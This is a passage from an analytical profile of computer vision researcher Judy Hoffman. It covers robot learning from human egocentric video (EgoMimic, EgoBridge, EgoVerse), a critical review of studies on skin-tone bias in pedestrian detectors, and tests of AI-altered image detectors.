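The team also compared merging tokens with deleting them. On a larger model with 98% of the tokens removed, merging gave 84.25% accuracy, compared with 79.22% for deleting tokens at random and 79.48% for deleting those that received the least attention. All three methods ran at nearly the same speed. The unmodified model scored 85.96% at about half that speed. Filling group A with the first half of the tokens and B with the second, instead of alternating, lowered accuracy by about three points.

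### Robot skills from camera glasses

Hoffman's most recent work, done mainly with Danfei Xu of Georgia Tech, applies domain adaptation to robots. UC Irvine lists her areas as computer vision and "Robotics & Reinforcement Learning".

Many robots now learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times by remote control, and a network called a policy learns to produce the same movements from the camera images. Collecting these demonstrations is slow. Egocentric video, which a camera records from the wearer's point of view, is much easier to collect because people can do the task with their own hands. In domain adaptation terms, the human video is the source domain and the robot is the target, but here both have labels, which are the recorded movements.

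In *EgoMimic*, Kareer, Patel and colleagues (2024) first made the human and robot data as alike as they could. People wore camera glasses that track the hands in three dimensions, and the robot carried an identical pair roughly where its eyes would be. Because a wearer's head moves during the task, software expressed each future hand position relative to the camera's position at the start of the movement. It also blacked out hands and robot arms in the images and drew a red line over each to show its direction. The team then trained one network on both kinds of data. Hoffman and Xu share credit equally as advisers.

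The system did better than ACT, a standard imitation method that used robot data only, in all three household tasks. But part of the gain came from the new design and not from the human video, and a version without human data separates the two:

| Task | ACT | EgoMimic without human data | EgoMimic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy into bowl, repeated (points) | 39 | 68 | 128 |
| Folding a shirt (success rate) | 55% | 73% | 88% |
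| Packing groceries (success rate) | 22% | 28% | 30% |

The human video raised the success rate in the grocery task by two percentage points, or one more success in 50 trials. People were also slowest at this task, giving two demonstrations a minute, compared with 23 for the toy and bowl.

The paper's boldest claim is that an extra hour of human data improves performance much more than an extra hour of robot data. With two hours of robot data and one of human data, EgoMimic scored 128 points in the bowl task, while ACT scored 74 with three hours of robot data. The claim is plausible, because an hour of human work yielded 1,400 demonstrations, compared with 135 from an hour of robot work. But the two systems differ in method as well as data, and Kareer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement comes from the architecture. The evidence on new surroundings is more striking. With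 human video from an unfamiliar scene and no robot data from it, EgoMimic scored 63 points in that scene, while a rival method with the same data scored 4.

### EgoBridge matches movements as well as images

A network trained on both human and robot images can still keep them in separate regions of its feature space and transfer little between them. Domain-adversarial training would bring the regions together, but it matches only the overall distributions, so a human reaching for a cup might be matched with a robot folding a sleeve. This is the same problem as with cars and bicycles, but with movements instead of classes. *EgoBridge* (Punamiya, Patel and colleagues, 2025) cites Hoffman's ADDA as an example of such global matching and proposes matching features and actions jointly.

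The method uses optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another at the lowest total cost. Let Cᵢⱼ be the cost of pairing human sample i with robot sample j, and let Tᵢⱼ be the amount of i assigned to j. The algorithm searches for a plan T that minimizes Σ Tᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ while using up all the samples. A small extra term smooths the plan so that the network can learn from it. The basic cost is the squared distance between the two samples' features.

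Matching on features alone would allow false pairs, so the method first compares movements. People often work two or three times faster than a remotely controlled robot, so comparing them moment by moment is misleading. Suppose a human hand passes through positions 0, 2, 4, 4 and a robot gripper through 0, 0, 2, 4. Compared step by step, the squared differences add up to 8. Dynamic time warping lets one moment in either sequence match several in the other, provided the order stays the same. Here it pairs the human's 0 with both of the robot's 0s, the human's 2 with the robot's 2, and both of the human's 4s with the robot's 4. The distance is now zero, as it should be, because the movements differ only in timing.

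For each robot sample, the algorithm finds the human sample with the smallest warped distance and multiplies that pair's cost by a small number λ. If the features of the matching pair are 4 apart and those of an unrelated pair are 3 apart, the squared distances are 16 and 9. With λ = 0.1, the costs become 1.6 and 9, so the transport plan gives more weight to the matching pair. Training minimizes the ordinary imitation error plus a weighted transport cost, which draws the features of paired samples together.

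The table gives success rates on a real robot in percent, with the number of trials in brackets. The 12 trials are a subset of the 48.

| Test | Robot data only | Both, no alignment | EgoMimic | EgoBridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scooping coffee, familiar setting (15) | 33 | 53 | 60 | 67 |
| Scooping coffee, new grinder and scene (15) | 7 | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| Putting a toy in a drawer (48) | 19 | 22 | 14 | 47 |
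| The same, drawers seen only in human data (12) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Folding laundry (18) | 28 | 33 | 33 | 72 |

EgoBridge's advertised gain of up to 44 percentage points comes from comparing it with the weakest methods on the laundry task. Compared with the best methods, the gain is 39 points, which is still large. On the familiar coffee task, EgoBridge and EgoMimic differed by a single trial. The test with unseen drawers is perhaps the most interesting because the robot had to make movements that only people had demonstrated, but the 33% success rate there comes from only four successes in twelve trials.

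Tests that removed or replaced parts of the method support the explanation. Success in the drawer task fell from 47% to 22% without any alignment, and to 33% with transport on features alone. Replacing time warping with a step-by-step comparison gave 14%, worse than no alignment, apparently because bad pairs do more harm than none.

Punamiya and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task, and they warn that time warping may be less informative when one policy learns many tasks. They leave other robot bodies, and internet video without recorded hand movements, to future work. Meta, DARPA and NSF funded the project, and Hoffman, Xu and Kareer, who is still Hoffman's student, advised it equally.

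### EgoVerse and the limits of more data

*EgoVerse* (2026) presents a dataset of 1,362 hours of human demonstrations, in about 80,000 recordings, covering 1,965 tasks, 240 scenes and 2,087 people. Companies supplied nearly all of the data. The academic partners recorded a smaller part, in which every laboratory performed the same six tasks under the same rules. Punamiya and Kareer led the project, and Hoffman is one of six academic principal investigators.

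Three laboratories then trained robots with different bodies on the controlled part. Adding human data improved performance by up to 30%, but one robot, whose build forced it to pack groceries differently from people, got worse at that task. Punamiya and colleagues next varied the amount and kind of human data while holding the robot data fixed. Neither eight hours of varied recordings from many places nor aligned recordings, which share the robot's task and setting, brought a significant gain alone. But two hours of aligned data were enough for the robot to benefit from two hours of varied data, and performance rose further as the varied data grew to eight hours.

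Once the team had a moderate amount of data, filming in more places improved a model's predictions of human movements more than filming longer in the same places. This suggests that further data collection should favor new places, but the team did not measure robot performance for this result and says that robot trials are still necessary.

Later work by others also found alignment useful. *Ego4WAM* (September 2026) found that aligned human demonstrations substantially improved performance in unfamiliar conditions and reduced the robot data a task needs. It also found that video without recorded movements remained useful, which bears on one of the problems EgoBridge left open. *HumanEgo* (2026) aims to use no robot demonstrations, starting instead from minutes of human video.

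Explicit alignment methods such as EgoBridge may matter less as robot models grow, much as better features reduced the need for adaptation in photographs. *ActiveScale* (2026) describes a result by Kareer and others in which joint training alone produced transfer from humans to robots, once the model had been pretrained on sufficiently diverse robot data.

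## Public statements on reliability, bias and jobs, and the studies behind them

Hoffman's public remarks are mostly about vision models that do well in tests and then fail in use. She has also spoken about bias, jobs and who gets into her field. Her research supports her remarks on reliability and bias, but not the one on jobs.

### Good test scores and snowy roads

In December 2018 Hoffman spoke at a workshop in Berkeley on attacks and anomalies in machine learning. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence paid for the workshop, according to the National Academies' *Robust Machine Learning Algorithms and Systems* (2019). Much work on robustness deals with adversarial examples, which are images altered on purpose to cause errors. Hoffman pointed to a more ordinary danger, the training data. The National Academies' *Recent Trends in Machine Learning, Part 3* (2019) summarizes her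 talk, so the wording below is not hers.

Hoffman said that models had come close to perfect scores on ImageNet, and that people expect the same in real use but are unlikely to get it. Photographs from social media, for example, tend to have good lighting and composition because people choose which ones to post.

Her remedy was domain adaptation, and she explained the theory behind it. A model's expected error in a new setting has an upper limit that rises with the distance between the source and target domains. Researchers can estimate that distance by training a second classifier to tell the two sets of images apart. The more often it is right, the farther apart the domains are. Domain-adversarial training uses such a classifier to reduce the distance.

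She also showed examples from street scenes. A model trained on Cityscapes confused a building in San Francisco with the road or sidewalk until her team adapted it, and one trained on computer-generated fall scenes made errors where winter scenes had snow. Rama Chellappa, who later led the Army project on synthetic data that she joined, asked what the field still had to solve. Hoffman answered that the field should rethink what counts as a domain and make the initial model less sensitive to both natural and artificial changes.

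She was blunter in the 2022 interview about her CAREER award, telling Georgia Tech that "systems today are brittle" because they depend so heavily on their first phase of learning. She still thought the technology was "already there for most circumstances" and that the hard part was handling the rare conditions reliably. She saw "a fair amount of work to do" before anyone put such methods on a phone or in a car.

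That last remark is about adaptation methods, not a forecast that driverless cars would stay off the roads. Waymo's robotaxis had driven an estimated 240 to 250 million miles by May 2026, according to The Argument's *No, Waymos aren't racist* (2026).

### Do detectors see everyone equally well?

By 2021 Hoffman had become interested in whether such failures affect some groups of people more than others, she said in CVPR Daily's *Women in Computer Vision*. She had already studied one case in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019), which compared how well standard detectors locate pedestrians with lighter and darker skin. Benjamin Wilson, the first author, was a doctoral student.

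The images came from BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. It has boxes around people but no record of their skin tone, so the team added skin tone labels using the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors devised to predict how easily skin burns in the sun. The team grouped types 1–3 as lighter and types 4–6 as darker. Three paid online workers labeled each person in the training images, and a label counted if two of them agreed. The team labeled the smaller validation set itself.

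In early labeling attempts, even a single annotator often gave different answers for the same person on different occasions, apparently because many of the cropped images were tiny. The team therefore kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, the area of a 100-by-100 square. That left 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people in the validation set.

The score, average precision, rises when a detector finds more of the people and falls when it gives more false alarms. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the human-drawn box, measured as intersection over union as in the Cityscapes tests, reaches a set threshold. Wilson and colleagues used several thresholds, including a loose one of 0.5 and a strict one of 0.75. A box of the right size that sits a fifth of its width too far left has an overlap of 0.8/1.2, or 0.67, so it counts as correct at 0.5 but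 not at 0.75.

On the strict test, eight detectors trained on COCO, a general collection of photographs, averaged 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people. On the loose test, they averaged 92.0% and 91.4%. So the detectors found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people.

Georgia Tech publicized the study in *Research Reveals Possibly Fatal Consequences of Algorithmic Bias* (2019), which said the models were nearly 5% less likely to detect darker-skinned pedestrians. That figure probably comes from the 4.6-point gap in a score averaged over ten thresholds, but the score is not a detection rate.

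### Occlusion, darkness and a small sample

Wilson and colleagues then tested whether the gap arose because darker-skinned people appeared more often at night or in crowds, where other people partly hid them. When the team removed everyone who was partly hidden, the gap on the strict test grew slightly. For a detector trained on BDD100K, the gap was 5.5 points in daylight, close to the 6.3 points for all hours. At night the detector did better on darker-skinned people, but there were only 15 of them.

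The appendix has a less favorable check. The eight COCO detectors had never trained on BDD100K, so the team could also test them on its much larger training set. The table gives their average scores, in percent, on the strict test.

| Images tested | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set, everyone | 67.1 | 55.9 | 11.2 |
| Validation set, nobody partly hidden | 74.6 | 62.1 | 12.5 |
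| Training set, everyone | 62.0 | 62.2 | −0.2 |
| Training set, nobody partly hidden | 68.6 | 65.1 | 3.5 |

On the larger set, the gap appears only when partly hidden people are excluded, and it is less than a third as large as on the smaller set. The main text's claim that the pattern persists on the training set is true only with that exclusion.

Sampling error is also a serious problem. By the team's cautious calculation, a score from 100 people could be off by up to 17 points, more than the gap itself. Confirming a gap of 5 points would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people, and the team knew of no academic driving dataset with that many pedestrians who appear large in the image. The results are consistent with a small difference in how exactly these detectors placed their boxes, but they are too weak to support the headlines about who gets hit by cars.

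BDD100K has about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned people as darker-skinned people, so ordinary training gives errors on them more total weight. To offset this, the team counted each error on a darker-skinned person three times, which raised that group's strict score from 53.5% to 58.3%. The lighter-skinned group's score also rose, from 59.8% to 63.4%, so the gap shrank only from 6.3 points to 5.1. Georgia Tech's article says the team corrected the inequity, but the paper claims only a partial reduction.

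### Research models and the cars on the road

The researchers in the study did not test any self-driving cars. Vox pointed this out at the time, according to The Week's *Self-driving cars 'less likely to spot black pedestrians'*, but added that they had little choice because companies do not open their data to scrutiny.

A more technical objection is that most self-driving cars don't rely on cameras alone. Courtney Ehrlichman made this case in The Drive's *Racist Self-Driving Cars Concerns Are (Well-Intentioned) Clickbait*, where she disclosed that one of the people she quoted was a client. Lidar and radar measure distance with laser light and radio waves, and neither registers color. This is a good argument for cars that carry those sensors, but it doesn't apply to Tesla's, which use only cameras, as The Argument points out. Ehrlichman also argued that a car has no need to recognize skin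 color, but that seems beside the point, because a detector can do worse on people who stand out less from the background without classifying their skin.

A separate team's study seemed for a while to support the 2019 result. In King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*, the researchers argued that carmakers usually build on the open-source systems the study tested, so their systems must have the same bias. The study's first draft reported that detectors missed darker-skinned pedestrians 7.5 percentage points more often. According to The Argument, that difference disappeared in the published version, in which the detectors missed 30.15% of lighter-skinned and 29.71% of darker-skinned people. The finding that detectors miss children more often seems more reliable.

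The Argument concludes that weak early models were racially biased and that better ones are not. That may be right, but the 2019 appendix is also consistent with the early gap never having been very large.

### ICON² compares like with like

Hoffman's group returned to the measurement problem in *ICON²* (2023), by Sruthi Sudhakar, Viraj Prabhu, Olga Russakovsky and Hoffman, the last author. The paper is about confounders, which are other differences between two groups that could produce a gap by themselves.

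In an invented example, a detector finds 90% of cars that look large in the picture and 60% of those that look small, regardless of neighborhood. If 20% of the cars look small in one neighborhood and 50% do in another, the detector will find 84% of the cars in the first and 75% in the second. This nine-point gap disappears when cars of the same apparent size are compared.

The method controls for such differences without retraining the detector. Sudhakar's team applied it to neighborhood income in New York, not to skin tone.

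*ICON²* neither confirms nor overturns the 2019 result, but it does show why such studies should control for size. The 2019 study left out small figures but did not match the remaining ones by size, so a difference in size could still account for part of the gap it found. A new study of skin tone would need to match figures by size and include many more people.

### Software that looks for AI-altered images

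The group has also stress-tested programs meant to tell real photographs from AI-altered ones. For *Semi-Truths*, Pal, Kruk and colleagues (2024) made about 1.47 million altered images from 27,600 real ones. Many of the changes are small, such as freckles added to a face. The method extends LANCE, her group's earlier tool for automatically making altered test images. Hoffman is the last of the paper's seven authors.

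Three of the six detectors tested classified nearly every image as real, which made them useless here. Of the other three, UniversalFakeDetect caught the most altered images, 87%, but flagged about two thirds of the real photographs as fake. DE-FAKE caught 71% and wrongly flagged nearly half of the real ones.

UniversalFakeDetect did best on altered facial features and worst on altered vegetation, while DE-FAKE did roughly the reverse. Pal and colleagues therefore suggest combining detectors, though a combination would still have to deal with the false alarms.

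### Officials, jobs and a panel on hype

Hoffman's CV lists a 2020 talk on bias in visual recognition for the US Embassy in Paris and a French AI institute, and a 2022 talk on measuring AI systems for NIST, the US standards agency. She also took part in Army meetings on synthetic data and trusted autonomy in 2020. The CV lists the hosts and subjects but not what she advised. Georgia Tech's archive also holds a faculty discussion of fairness from November 2019 and her seminar on bias in vision systems from October 2021.

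She has said much less about jobs. For *AI: Am I?* (2023), Georgia Tech asked its researchers common questions about AI, and Georgia Trend ran a version as sponsored content, titled *AI: Am I … being replaced?*. Hoffman said that every disruptive technology changes the kinds of work people do. "Some jobs will go away and some new jobs will emerge," she said, adding that it is hard to predict which ones until the change is well under way. Her view is cautious and fairly conventional, and she has done no labor research to give it special weight. The article's more quotable lines, including one that calls a Terminator-like scenario far-fetched, come from her colleagues.

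Her CV also lists an April 2023 panel on "Safety and Hype in AI" but gives only the title. None of her interviews, talks or papers described here contains a statement on AI alignment, catastrophic risk or regulation.

### Women in Computer Vision

Hoffman co-founded Women in Computer Vision in 2015 and helped organize its first workshop, at CVPR that year. *WiCV 2021* (Goel, Kalavakonda and colleagues, 2022) describes the eighth workshop, held alongside the online CVPR of 2021, which aimed to support women in the field and make them more visible. According to her CV, Hoffman mentored at Women in Computer Vision events seven times between 2018 and 2023, and gave two keynote talks.

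In a 2021 interview, CVPR Daily asked Hoffman what she wanted to achieve in her career. She said she had faith that the research community would make progress together, and expected to take more pride in her students' success than in her own. One sign of that success, she said, would be a student having an exciting conversation with another researcher about their joint work, without her being there or even knowing about it.

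Hoffman said she wanted to keep working on access, resources and mentorship for underrepresented groups, especially women. She said women at the top schools have at least some people encouraging them to stay in the field, while those at many other schools are "sort of unseen" because they have no big name attached to promote them.
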